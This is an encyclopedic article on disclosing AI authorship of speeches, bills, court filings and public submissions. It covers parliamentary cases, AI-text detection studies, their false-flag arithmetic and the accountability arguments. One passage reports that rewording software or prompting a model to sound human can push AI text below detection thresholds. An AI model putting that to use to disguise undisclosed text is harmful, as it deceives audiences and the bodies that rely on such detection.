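# Disclosure of AI authorship in parliaments, courts, debates and public submissions

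## What it means to deliver words an AI wrote

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to a typed instruction, called a prompt. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, members of parliament, lawyers, debaters and citizens have used such systems to draft speeches, court filings and letters to public authorities. A named person then speaks or signs the words, and other people make decisions based partly on them. Disclosure of AI authorship means telling those people, or the officers of the body where they sit, that one used AI and for what. Few people who deliver AI-drafted words do this, and whether they should is disputed.

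The dispute has become practical because drafting with AI now takes almost no effort and the result is hard to recognise. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, got a complete bill out of ChatGPT in 15 seconds from a prompt of about 250 characters, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, and the council passed it unanimously. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which readers could tell AI text from human text only 50 to 55% of the time, close to chance, and evidence that AI text can persuade people politically. The Economist estimated in September 2026 that a tenth of the words spoken in the British House of Commons, and a fifth in Canada's, came from AI. The Canadian press-gallery journalist Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, thought the Canadian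 figure looked high and doubted the detection software, but was not very surprised.

The problem arises in legislatures, courts, judged debates (contests in which judges award the win) and official decisions open to submissions, such as a planning application or a consultation on a draft regulation. All four involve a deliberative body, meaning one that decides, or advises on a decision, after hearing reasons. The people who decide treat the words as the deliverer's reasons, whoever or whatever drafted them.

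| Setting | Who listens | Who may answer back | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Fellow members, the press, voters | Other members, sometimes in the middle of the speech | The chair, for breaches of procedure; voters, at the next election |
| Court | A judge, sometimes a jury | The opposing party, as of right | The judge; for lawyers, the professional regulator too |
| Judged debate | The judges and perhaps a small audience | The opposing side, in its rebuttal | The judges, through the result; the organisers, by disqualification |
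| Decision open to submissions | Officials who read or sort the submissions | Usually nobody on the spot; officials may reply when they decide | Seldom anyone, though officials may give the submission little weight |

An opposing lawyer has both a motive and a right to check every case cited in a court filing. Nobody has much reason to check the claims in one of thousands of letters to a public consultation about a bypass. So a mistake that an opponent would catch within days in court may go unnoticed in the consultation, and a rule that works in one setting may do little in another.

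### Five levels of AI contribution

The question of whether someone "used AI" is too coarse. Suppose a member of parliament has three minutes, or about 400 words, to speak on a housing bill that would let councils take over homes that have stood empty for two years. She supports it, partly because of a row of empty flats above the shops in her town. An AI system could contribute to her speech at any of five levels.

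1. Spelling correction. She writes the speech and the AI system corrects spelling and grammar. Perhaps ten words change.
2. Research summary. The AI system condenses the bill and a long committee report into one page, and she writes the speech from that page. Every sentence is hers, but some of the facts are only as good as the summary.
3. Restructuring of her notes. She has a jumbled page: the flats, a letter from a tenant, a doubt about compensation for owners. The AI system puts these in order and writes the sentences that join them. The points are hers, while the order and maybe half the wording are not.
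4. Full draft, which she edits. She asks for a three-minute speech in favour of the bill, cuts a paragraph, puts in the flats and strikes out a statistic that she cannot trace.
5. Full draft, which she reads out unseen. She prints the page and meets it for the first time on her feet.

The fifth level does occur. Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, was partway through a speech against creating advocacy offices when he read the chamber a chatbot's note to its user: "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section." Oliver then carried on, according to Beschizza (2026) in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*.

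Under the most workable definition, a text is AI-written when most of its wording came from an AI system, even if a person asked for it and edited it. It is AI-assisted when a person wrote it and used AI for research, correction or partial rewriting. Levels 1 and 2 are therefore AI-assisted, and level 5 is AI-written. Level 4 is also AI-written unless the member's editing replaces most of the sentences. Level 3 can be either, depending on how many joining sentences the system supplied.

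Counting words is simple, but it ignores who supplied the arguments. At level 2 a member may take from the summary an argument she would never have thought of, and her speech still counts as AI-assisted, while at level 4 she may dictate every argument in a long prompt and the speech still counts as AI-written. British MPs disagree about which of these should worry people more. The Conservative MP Luke Evans, in PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, was worried about anyone who would "outsource either opinions or ideas to a computer". His party colleague Ben Obese-Jecty cared about the wording, and thought that members who want their own style have to write speeches from scratch.

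Researchers have not settled where to draw the line between human and AI authorship. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), which reports a survey about AI use in computer science, defines human involvement as high when the author supplies most of the contribution and initiative and closely checks what the AI produces. Involvement is low when the AI supplies most of both and the author checks loosely. A member of parliament who has an AI system write a whole speech and then checks it line by line fits neither description.

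Whether disclosure seems necessary also depends on who is judging. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 people in the United States a short description of someone writing with AI help, such as a job applicant writing a cover letter or someone writing a tutorial. Participants took the role of either the reader or the writer and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The writers' odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower than the readers'. This is a difference in odds, not in the share who said yes. For example, if 80 in 100 readers said yes, about 45 in 100 writers would.

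That gap between readers and writers appears when the writer gave little direction and let the AI lead. In the same statistical model, it almost closes when the writer steered the AI towards a definite goal, because readers then found disclosure less necessary and writers found it more necessary. Both groups also found disclosure more necessary when the writer pasted in the AI's text with few changes, and when the writer could not have produced comparable work alone. The writer's effort made no measurable difference. If this carries over to parliament, readers and writers will disagree most about a member who let the AI lead, which is also when readers most want disclosure. It may not carry over, because the participants judged imagined cases, none of which was a political speech.

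Even a well-documented episode can be hard to place. In November 2026 the Mail on Sunday published photographs connected with a speech by Prime Minister Andy Burnham to Welsh Labour. Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a finished draft and that nobody used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026). On that account, the AI contributed nothing to the speech. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, wrote that the adviser was using ChatGPT "to edit a speech", which would put it between levels 1 and 3.

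### Announced and unannounced AI speeches

The levels describe how a text was produced, regardless of what the person delivering it tells the audience. A speaker can fully disclose the origin of a level 5 speech, as the speakers who gave the first well-known ones did.

On 20 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Luke Evans told the House of Commons "I think this may be a first" and said he was going to quote. He then read a speech about the country's year that covered the furlough scheme, Brexit and the health service and closed with a line from Winston Churchill. The official record, Hansard's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022), shows that Kevin Brennan, a Labour member, interrupted to ask whether Evans or artificial intelligence had written it. Evans confirmed that ChatGPT had. He had asked it for "a Churchillian speech" about how the country had fared in the past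 year, and his office counted 324 words in the result. He went on to call for a regulator for algorithms and AI.

Brennan later read out a ChatGPT text of his own, on AI and music, and disclosed at the end that ChatGPT had written it. He joked that the Clerks, the officials who advise the chair on procedure, must be wondering whether so long a quotation was in order. He also said that other members might already have done the same and "not fessed up".

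In January 2023, US Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House resolution written by ChatGPT. *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (Akin Gump, 2023) records the prompt. Two days after that note appeared, his colleague Jake Auchincloss read a two-paragraph ChatGPT speech on the House floor. *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (Auchincloss's office, 2023) reports that he had refined the prompt several times, and that he told a reporter about a dozen colleagues were present and "I bet none of them knew". The press learned at once that ChatGPT had written the speech. On 6 February the Australian MP Julian Hill read a passage about students who cheat with AI, admitted that no human had written it, then read a second passage and made the same admission. In *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2023), Hill added that he did not think he had broken any standing orders, the permanent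 rules of a parliament's procedure. An opposition member, Aaron Violi, gave a speech partly written by ChatGPT the same day (Intermedium, 2023).

These politicians had little to lose by disclosing, because the AI's authorship was the point of the exercise. Without the reveal, Evans's speech would have been dull and would not have made the news. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who sponsored the Porto Alegre bill on the cost of replacing stolen water meters, had the opposite incentive. AP reported that he put ChatGPT's text before his 35 colleagues without changing a word or mentioning where it came from, and revealed its origin only after the bill had become law. He said, in remarks carried by Fox News, that if he had disclosed it earlier the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He may have been wrong about that, but he wanted the bill to pass and acted on that belief.

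Routine use of AI resembles Rosário's conduct more than Evans's, because speakers don't announce it. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many MPs draft speeches with tools like ChatGPT every day. He and his staff play "ChatGPT Bingo", guessing which speeches used AI by listening for stock phrases such as "I rise to speak in support of".

### Four duties

People who object to a speech like Oliver's, or to Rosário's bill, may do so because nobody said AI was involved, because nobody checked the text, because nobody will take responsibility for it, or because the work is not the deliverer's own. Each complaint corresponds to a separate duty, and a deliverer can meet any one of the four while breaking the rest.

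Disclosure means telling the audience, or the body's officers, that one used AI and for what. Evans did this in front of the whole House, but his text misattributed to Churchill a line that begins "Success is not final, failure is not fatal". Ramirez Uribe (2024), in *DeSantis ended his 2024 presidential campaign quoting Winston Churchill*, reports that the International Churchill Society found no trace of it in fifty million words by and about Churchill. So Evans disclosed his use of AI and still read a false quotation into the record. He had not written the words and, since he presented them as a quotation, he was not asserting them as his own view either. This does not count heavily against him because he was showing his colleagues a new machine, but it would be more serious in an ordinary speech.

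Verification is checking that the facts and citations in a text are real and correct, and some rules require the person delivering the text to certify that they have done this. Suppose someone has an AI system draft an objection to a planning application, checks every figure and policy number, corrects two of them, and submits the letter anonymously without mentioning AI. This person has verified the letter but has not disclosed the use of AI or taken responsibility for the text, and the letter is not their own work.

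To adopt words is to make them one's own by signing or speaking them, and so become answerable for them. A member who speaks in her own name adopts what she says, without any special declaration, unless she marks it as someone else's, which is why Evans's "I am going to quote" mattered. Oliver's speech is close to a case of adoption alone. He is as answerable for that passage as for any other, although he had evidently not read it through, a chatbot had phrased it, and he disclosed this only by accident.

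An originality rule requires the words or the arguments to be the deliverer's own work. A rule about words alone would let a speaker use an AI's arguments, while a rule about arguments alone would let a speaker read out an AI's sentences. Suppose a student enters a debate contest that has an originality rule and also asks entrants to state any AI use. She builds her own case from an AI research summary and writes every sentence herself, but leaves the statement blank. One of her figures turns out to be an AI fabrication, and when challenged on it, she blames the chatbot. Her speech is original, but she has failed on disclosure, verification and adoption.

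The importance of each duty varies across the five levels. Verification already matters at level 2, because a wrong figure from the AI can get into a speech even if the speaker writes every word. Originality of wording becomes an issue only at level 3.

Disclosing AI authorship can also be a way to disown the words. In May 2023 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, stopped partway through a speech to parliament and said, "What I have just read here is not from me." RTÉ's *Danish Prime Minister delivers speech partly written by AI* reports that she added that it was not from any other human either. Her remark fully disclosed the AI's role and also disclaimed the words. A member who says "I had AI draft this, and I stand by every word" discloses the same fact but takes responsibility for the text. Under a rule that requires only the label "written with AI", the audience cannot tell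 whether the speaker stands by the words.

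## How much undisclosed AI text there is and how it is detected

Estimates of undisclosed AI text depend on AI detectors, software that judges from wording whether an AI system produced a text. For legislatures in 2026, the estimates range from 2% to 27% of texts. The analysts looked at different chambers and also classified texts differently. A speech with one AI-written paragraph can count as AI, partly AI or human, depending on the analysis.

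### Written statements and motions

The most detailed study covers documents but not speeches. Suvanto and colleagues collected 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish parliamentary texts dated from 2021 to April 2026. The Swedish texts are motions, which are proposals by members. The British texts are written statements from Hansard, although Chalmers University of Technology also calls them motions in its press release on the study, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. Written statements come almost entirely from ministers, who usually sign what their officials draft, so the British figures are mostly about government departments rather than ordinary MPs.

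To build a detector, the researchers needed human and AI texts on the same subjects, so that it would learn differences in wording rather than topic. They picked 1,400 texts from each country, all published before mid-2021. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarised each one and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary alone, much as a politician might give a chatbot a few key points. For Britain, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini also wrote a set, and the researchers used 700 texts from each model. They removed the punctuation, split the texts into paragraphs and dropped those shorter than 30 words.

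Their detector adds up weights. It computes a score

*s* = α + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

where each *f* is the number of times a word, or a pair of neighbouring words, occurs in the text, each *w* is the weight of that word or pair, and α is a constant. A weight starts at (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(*c*₁ + *c*₀), where *c*₁ and *c*₀ count the word's occurrences in the AI and the human training texts. A word found 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human ones starts at 20/40 = 0.5, and a word found only in human texts starts at −1. In each of many rounds, the program then classifies every training paragraph, totals for each word the mistakes in the paragraphs that contain it, and only after that adjusts all the weights together. A score of zero or more means AI-written.

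The method adds up word weights, so anyone can see why a text got its score. One AI-written sentence, about the government working with partners for peace and prosperity, scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which human authors prefer, cut the score to 8.8. Replacing several more words with synonyms cut it to 2.9, which is still on the AI side. A human-written statement on whaling scored −11.8 even though it contains "constructive", a word with a strong AI weight.

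The detector correctly classified 95.0% of the British paragraphs and 97.2% of the Swedish paragraphs that the researchers had held back from training. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written British paragraphs and 4.3% of the Swedish ones. The researchers then scored each of the newer texts as a whole and also paragraph by paragraph, flagging a text in the second method if at least one paragraph was classified as AI-written. In the second method they ignored scores too close to zero to be reliable, which left 3.7% of British and 2.1% of Swedish texts unclassified.

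| UK, calendar year | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged | Sweden, session | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
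| 2026, to April | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26, to April | 6.47% | 9.43% |

Scoring a whole text misses most partial AI use, because the human wording in a long statement outweighs a single AI paragraph. In Sweden the whole-text figure is still about two-thirds of the paragraph-level figure, which suggests that many motions are AI-written from start to finish. In Britain it is about a seventh, and the jump in 2026 comes from roughly seven statements out of 330. Suvanto and colleagues warn that the two countries may not be directly comparable, because the languages differ and the Swedish detector was trained on text from only one AI model.

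The researchers also looked for disclosure by searching the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot", "Gemini", "language model" and plain "AI", and reading every text that contained one. None disclosed any use of AI, although guidance for parliaments recommends labelling it. A minister could have disclosed it elsewhere or in vaguer words, but it seems very unlikely that many did.

### What a single flag is worth

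ChatGPT was not publicly available in 2021, so the texts from that year that were flagged as AI-written were false positives. The paragraph-level method wrongly flagged 2.35% of that year's British statements, or about 18 documents. Chalmers University of Technology states that the check on the 2021 texts made only one error, but this is true of the whole-text method, not the paragraph-level one.

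The 2.35% allows a rough calculation of how many later flags were false. Suppose the detector misses nothing, and let *q* be the share of statements that really contain AI text. The detector then flags all of *q*, plus 2.35% of the rest:

share flagged = *q* + 0.0235 × (1 − *q*)

For 2022, the share flagged is 0.0351, which gives *q* = 0.0119. Out of 10,000 statements, 119 would contain AI text, and the detector would flag all of them along with 232 of the 9,881 human ones, so about two flags in three would be false. For 2026, the share flagged is 0.1545, which gives *q* = 0.134. Out of 10,000 statements, the detector would flag 1,342 correctly and 203 wrongly, so about one flag in eight would be false. The detector's error rates are the same in both years, so a flag is more likely to be correct in 2026 only because more statements contain AI text.

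Probably more than two in three of the statements flagged in 2022 were false positives. ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so hardly any of the year's statements could have come from it. The increase in flagged statements from 2.35% to 3.51% was from about 18 to about 27, which could be due to chance alone.

Assuming that the detector misses nothing is generous, but relaxing the assumption hardly changes how reliable a flag is. If the detector missed half of the AI text, one in nine flags for 2026 would be false. The estimate of AI use would change much more, rising from 13% of statements to 27%.

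False alarms add roughly the same amount each year, a little over two percentage points, so they do not distort the trend. For them to explain the whole rise to 15.45%, human officials would have had to start writing so much more like chatbots that the false alarm rate grew more than sixfold in five years. Some of this may have happened, since officials now read a lot of AI text, but it is very unlikely to account for the whole rise. Nobody can measure it without a sample of 2026 statements known to be written by humans.

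If the detector flagged a particular minister's statement in 2026, there is still roughly a one in eight chance that it was written without AI. Several flags for the same minister are weaker evidence than they seem, because false flags are not independent. If they were independent, with a 2.35% chance for each human-written statement, three flags in five statements would happen by luck about once in 8,000 cases. But a minister whose office writes in stock phrases will be flagged repeatedly for the same reason.

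Suvanto and colleagues found that a stricter threshold, which ignored British paragraphs scoring between −10 and 10, could bring false flags for 2021 close to zero but left about 18% of texts unclassified. Even when a flag is correct, the minister may not know that an official used a chatbot. After measuring AI text in American and Chinese government documents, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) similarly argue in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* that public reports should stress aggregate trends and uncertainty rather than confident claims about single documents.

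### Spoken debates

The best-known estimates for speeches come from The Economist, which attributed a tenth of the words in the British House of Commons and a fifth in Canada's to AI. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the magazine used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check comments, speeches and questions of more than 100 words from Hansard. Canada's share reached a fifth in late 2025 and was the second highest in a comparison that also covered Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Smith adds that Australia was level with Canada and that the House of Lords was higher than the Commons.

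The 100-word minimum makes sense, as explained below, but it excludes interruptions and short questions, which members are more likely to improvise. The AI share of everything spoken is therefore probably lower than the headline figure. That figure is also a share of words, so it cannot be compared with the Westminster study's share of statements.

Canadian MPs' replies to the analysis don't settle much. Some flatly denied using AI to write what they say, while Sandra Cobena, a Conservative, thought "everybody's using artificial intelligence". Her colleague Luc Berthold uses it for research and said he will probably put a sentence from it in a speech if it is really good. A detector would most likely miss a speech with only one such sentence.

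*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) reports a smaller test with a better control, on the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Allen paired each of 300 extracts from after ChatGPT's release with one from before it, of similar length and from the same type of business. Pangram flagged 43 of the later extracts as fully or partly AI-written, and none of the earlier ones. The share flagged was 1% in 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the 2026 election. The flagged extracts came from all the major parties and included prepared answers by ministers.

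When a test finds no errors in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For Allen's 300 earlier extracts that is 1%, so at worst about three of his 43 flags were false alarms. A single flag in his sample is therefore stronger evidence than a paragraph flag from Westminster. His percentages are less certain. The three periods seem to have had about 100 extracts each, which gives the 27% a margin of error of nearly nine points either way, and some members appear more than once. The election also changed the membership, so part of the last increase may come from new members rather than existing members changing their habits. Allen notes that he did not choose the extracts to represent all debate and that Pangram does not work on Welsh.

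### How accurate the commercial detectors are

Pangram is a neural network, so a list of word weights can't explain its decisions. It cuts a text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into a label (human, mixed or AI) and an estimated AI share. A Pangram spokesperson told Semafor that the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of human texts as AI (*AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*).

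Independent tests give similar results when the human text is clearly human. In the main 2025 test, by the economists Jabarian and Imas, Pangram was the only detector that could keep false flags below 0.5% without losing accuracy, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake.

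*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. At that rate, if 1,000 of 10,000 Westminster speeches were AI-written and Pangram caught them all, it would also wrongly flag about two of the other 9,000. But the rate may differ for speeches, which are unlike abstracts and web pages, and Allen's 300 extracts are the closest thing to a direct check.

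The rate of false flags also depends on which labels an analyst counts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT. False flags were very rare when only the "AI" label counted, but Pangram's became much more common when "mixed" labels were included. Allen counted texts that were "partly" AI, though his clean control suggests that this added few false flags.

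Detectors also disagree with each other, mainly about text that one of them labels AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on only ten of the human ones but called 108 of the AI ones human. The 108 disagreements are more likely to be GPTZero's misses than Pangram's false alarms, because Pangram rarely flags old human-written text as AI.

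Detectors can miss more AI text when new models arrive. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 old abstracts. They trained their own detectors on the rewrites and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. Pangram also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

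Retraining on every model does not fully solve this. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors together, the set caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. So even if false alarms don't distort a trend, misses can. If many MPs switched to a model the detector had not been trained on, measured AI use would fall while real use stayed the same or rose.

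Some institutions act on single flags anyway. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the AI conference NeurIPS screened one track of its 2026 submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, without review.

### Short, translated, edited and formulaic texts

Short texts provide little evidence for a detector. In testing, the Westminster detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of single human paragraphs, but only about one in 770 whole statements from 2021. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that Pangram works well on texts of more than 100 words that are written in full sentences and are of a kind common online. A speaker who delivers 400 words in three minutes takes 45 seconds to say 100 words, and many questions to ministers are shorter than that.

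*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that, according to Pangram's own documentation, the tool cannot judge AI translations, so a member who writes a speech in one language and has a machine translate it may get a meaningless score. Canada's Hansard appears in English and French, and an analysis of the English version would include translated French speeches unless the analysts removed them. Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. In the test on web pages, Pangram 4 caught 71% of it, and a free detector caught 36%.

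AI-edited text is harder still to classify, because people disagree about whether it should count as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had an AI system lightly edit human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, and none of the 2013–15 originals. A member who writes her own speech and has a chatbot smooth it could therefore get the same flag as one who reads out a chatbot's draft.

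Whether a detector is wrong to flag human text edited by AI depends on how AI text is defined. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. Because these definitions conflict, the test did not score Pangram on edited human text. Pangram 4.1 averaged 97.5% on the other three kinds of text.

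Deliberate disguise can make AI text harder to detect. In the *Academic Integrity* test, fewer than 4% of the flagged rewrites remained detectable after software reworded them to sound human. Earlier evaluations had found that Pangram held up against such rewording, according to Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose own work Pangram helped to fund. Suvanto and colleagues tried an online rewording tool on one AI-written sentence, and its score barely changed. When they asked Gemini to make the sentence sound more human, the score fell just below the detection threshold, but the sentence became much shorter. At worst, a detector flags a member who used AI to polish a text and clears one who used it to write everything and then disguised it.

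Smith objects to the Canadian figure on the grounds that parliamentary speech is formulaic. MPs there read out talking points from their leaders' offices, and backbenchers get speeches written by civil servants, so much of what they say sounded mechanical before chatbots existed. The evidence that formulaic text is mistaken for AI text is mixed. The AI-written sentence that scored 13.6 begins "The Government will continue to work with our partners", and an official could easily have written it. But Pangram found almost no AI text in the American and Chinese government documents from 2021 that Atkinson and O'Bryan tested, although these are very formulaic. By 2026 it put the AI share at 5% of the American text and 7% of the Chinese.

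So stock phrases alone probably don't explain a fifth of Canadian speech. But shared scripts could still make AI use look more widespread than it is. If a leader's office writes one set of talking points with a chatbot and thirty MPs read them out, the detector correctly finds thirty AI-written passages, even though only one person used AI.

### Counting telltale phrases

Phrases such as "I rise to speak", which Mike Reader's office listens for in its bingo, are weaker evidence of AI use than the results of any of these detectors. Suvanto and colleagues mention that the BBC's statistics programme *More or Less* asked in 2025 whether anyone could prove that MPs use AI for speeches, and that the discussion centred on a few such expressions. When use of a phrase suddenly jumps across a whole chamber, chatbots are a reasonable guess, but members also copy one another, so a phrase can spread among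 people who never use a chatbot.

The phrase is very weak evidence that any single speech was written by AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of human speeches and 20% of AI-written ones contain it, and that a tenth of all speeches are AI-written. Among 1,000 speeches, 20 AI-written ones and 18 human ones would contain the phrase. Nearly half the speeches containing it would therefore be human-written, even though it is ten times as common in AI text. The Westminster detector does better because it weighs every word and word pair in the text, including those that suggest a human author.

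Lists of phrases also go out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the vocabulary of their 23 models and found that the more two models' word choices differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. A list based on 2023 chatbots may miss AI-written speeches from 2026 and still flag people who have always used those words.

In Pro Rhetoric's *In a Veteran Speechwriter's Hard-Wrought Work, Claude Finds Dozens of AI 'Tells'*, a professional speechwriter who does not use AI to help write speeches describes testing two of her recent ones. She gave them to Anthropic's chatbot Claude with a long prompt for spotting AI writing, which a colleague at the Professional Speechwriters Association had circulated. Claude found dozens of signs of AI in the speeches.

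## Accountability and the comparison with human ghostwriters

A perfect detector could identify the speeches an AI system wrote, but it would not establish why the speakers should have disclosed this. One possible reason is accountability.

1. A deliberative body needs a person who answers for each claim put to it.
2. To answer for a claim, a person must have understood and endorsed it.
3. AI drafting lets people deliver claims that they have neither understood nor endorsed.
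4. Nothing in the delivery shows the audience when this has happened.
5. So anyone who delivers AI-drafted words should tell the audience.

Bill Oliver's speech in New Brunswick makes the argument look very strong, because he read out sentences he plainly had not understood or endorsed and took 13 minutes to notice.

### The Oliver speech

On 9 June 2026, the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick was debating Bill 46, the Energy Sector Consumer Advocate Act, at second reading. Oliver, a Progressive Conservative, spoke for just under 34 minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026) gives timings from the official video. A little over 20 minutes in, Oliver read out the note about a version that "reads like a legislative speech rather than a series of short points". Six minutes later he read out another, introducing "a more developed and flowing version" of a section, and again carried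 on. Less than half a minute before the end, he began a third, "This section adds roughly", then broke off and said "excuse me", according to the transcript in Gillham's *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern* (2026). Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* has "ends" instead of "adds". Chatbots often finish a draft by estimating its length, so the third note was probably an estimate of that kind.

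It is not publicly known which AI system produced the notes or who used it. *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on the legal humour blog Lowering the Bar based on CBC reporting, quotes Oliver's admission that he had "employed AI to help prepare speaking notes", which could mean that a member of staff used it for him. He said that "AI prompts were not removed" when the final version went to print, but did not name who should have removed them. What he read out were parts of the system's replies, not prompts. The notes suggest that somebody had a set of short points and asked the system more than once for something smoother. A person therefore probably put some work into the speech, and the points may have been Oliver's own, but he almost certainly had not read the printed text through.

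The Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Journal of Assembly* (2026), the official record of the assembly's decisions, contains no ruling on the speech for that day. Debate on Bill 46 resumed, and the Speaker stopped it for adjournment. Earlier in the sitting, the government had proposed him as one of eleven members of a committee to modernise the assembly's rules, but the House refused to take that motion without notice.

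The public reacted weeks later, after a clip spread from Reddit. Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026) reported on 27 July that Oliver had made no public statement. By 5 August he had confirmed using AI, according to CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026). The party's interim leader, Glen Savoie, called it a mistake and said that Oliver recognised the importance of "making sure that it's our voices that are heard" in the chamber. The remarks quoted in Lowering the Bar don't mention a penalty. Megan Mitton of the Green Party said that members were "not elected to come here and have generative AI write 40-minute speeches", and that she had noticed many other examples.

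She may well be right. Gillham ran a detector over the assembly's debates for the 12 months to mid-May 2026 and flagged nine of Oliver's 34 longer speeches, or 26.5%. The average for the 28 members who spoke often enough to compare was 26.1%. Gillham's company sells the detector, so the overall rate deserves some doubt, but the comparison between members depends less on the detector's accuracy. Oliver left the notes in, but on these figures used AI about as much as the average member of that group.

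### Testing the argument

A deliberative body does not need a person to answer for every claim. A planning officer can look up a policy number cited in an anonymous letter, and an argument about what a clause means is equally good whoever makes it. Parliamentary committees publish reports that no single member could defend line by line. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses a 2025 paper by Levy, who argues that in large scientific collaborations, too, often nobody can answer for the paper as a whole, and that this undermines a common reason for refusing to count AI as an author.

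A body needs someone to answer for claims it cannot check. When the member in the housing debate says a tenant wrote to her about the empty flats, the House has only her word. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), a paper about scholarship produced with AI, calls for a statement of who makes the judgment, who explains the reasons and who can withdraw the result. Those questions also apply well to a speech. Someone must be able to produce the letter, or correct the record if there was none.

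Whether answering for a claim takes understanding depends on what "answer" means. The philosopher David Shoemaker separates answerability, roughly the ability to give one's reasons when asked, from accountability, which is being open to blame or penalty. A minister who signs a written statement without reading it is accountable for it immediately, but she cannot give reasons for it until an official briefs her. If a deliberative body only needs someone to blame, Oliver is enough, whether or not he understands the claim. Understanding is essential if the body needs someone who can give reasons, but it is much harder to believe that it needs this for every sentence.

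So the argument has to use the stricter meaning throughout, and it fits some settings better than others. Where members can interrupt a speech or a judge can ask questions, the proceedings depend on speakers being able to reply. In a consultation that receives ten thousand letters, no one will contact the writers to question them.

Requiring speakers to endorse what they say is harder to defend than requiring them to understand it. Lawyers argue for clients they doubt, and debaters argue whichever side they are assigned. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it properly because she recognises that the evidence supports it, and who can answer her pupils' questions about it. An audience can reasonably demand that speakers commit themselves to their words and be able to defend them, whatever they privately believe.

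AI drafting makes it possible to speak without understanding. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, writes that the models are "sometimes" separating words from genuine human thought. That qualifier is important because a member who gets a full draft, checks every line, rejects a statistic and adds her own evidence may understand her speech better than a colleague who wrote his in a hurry from memory.

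A few questions about the content will usually expose a speaker who does not understand the speech, whether a chatbot or an aide wrote it. Kevin Brennan found out who had written Luke Evans's speech by interrupting to ask. But questioning requires a live audience that is paying attention. Oliver, for example, twice read out what amounted to a confession and kept going.

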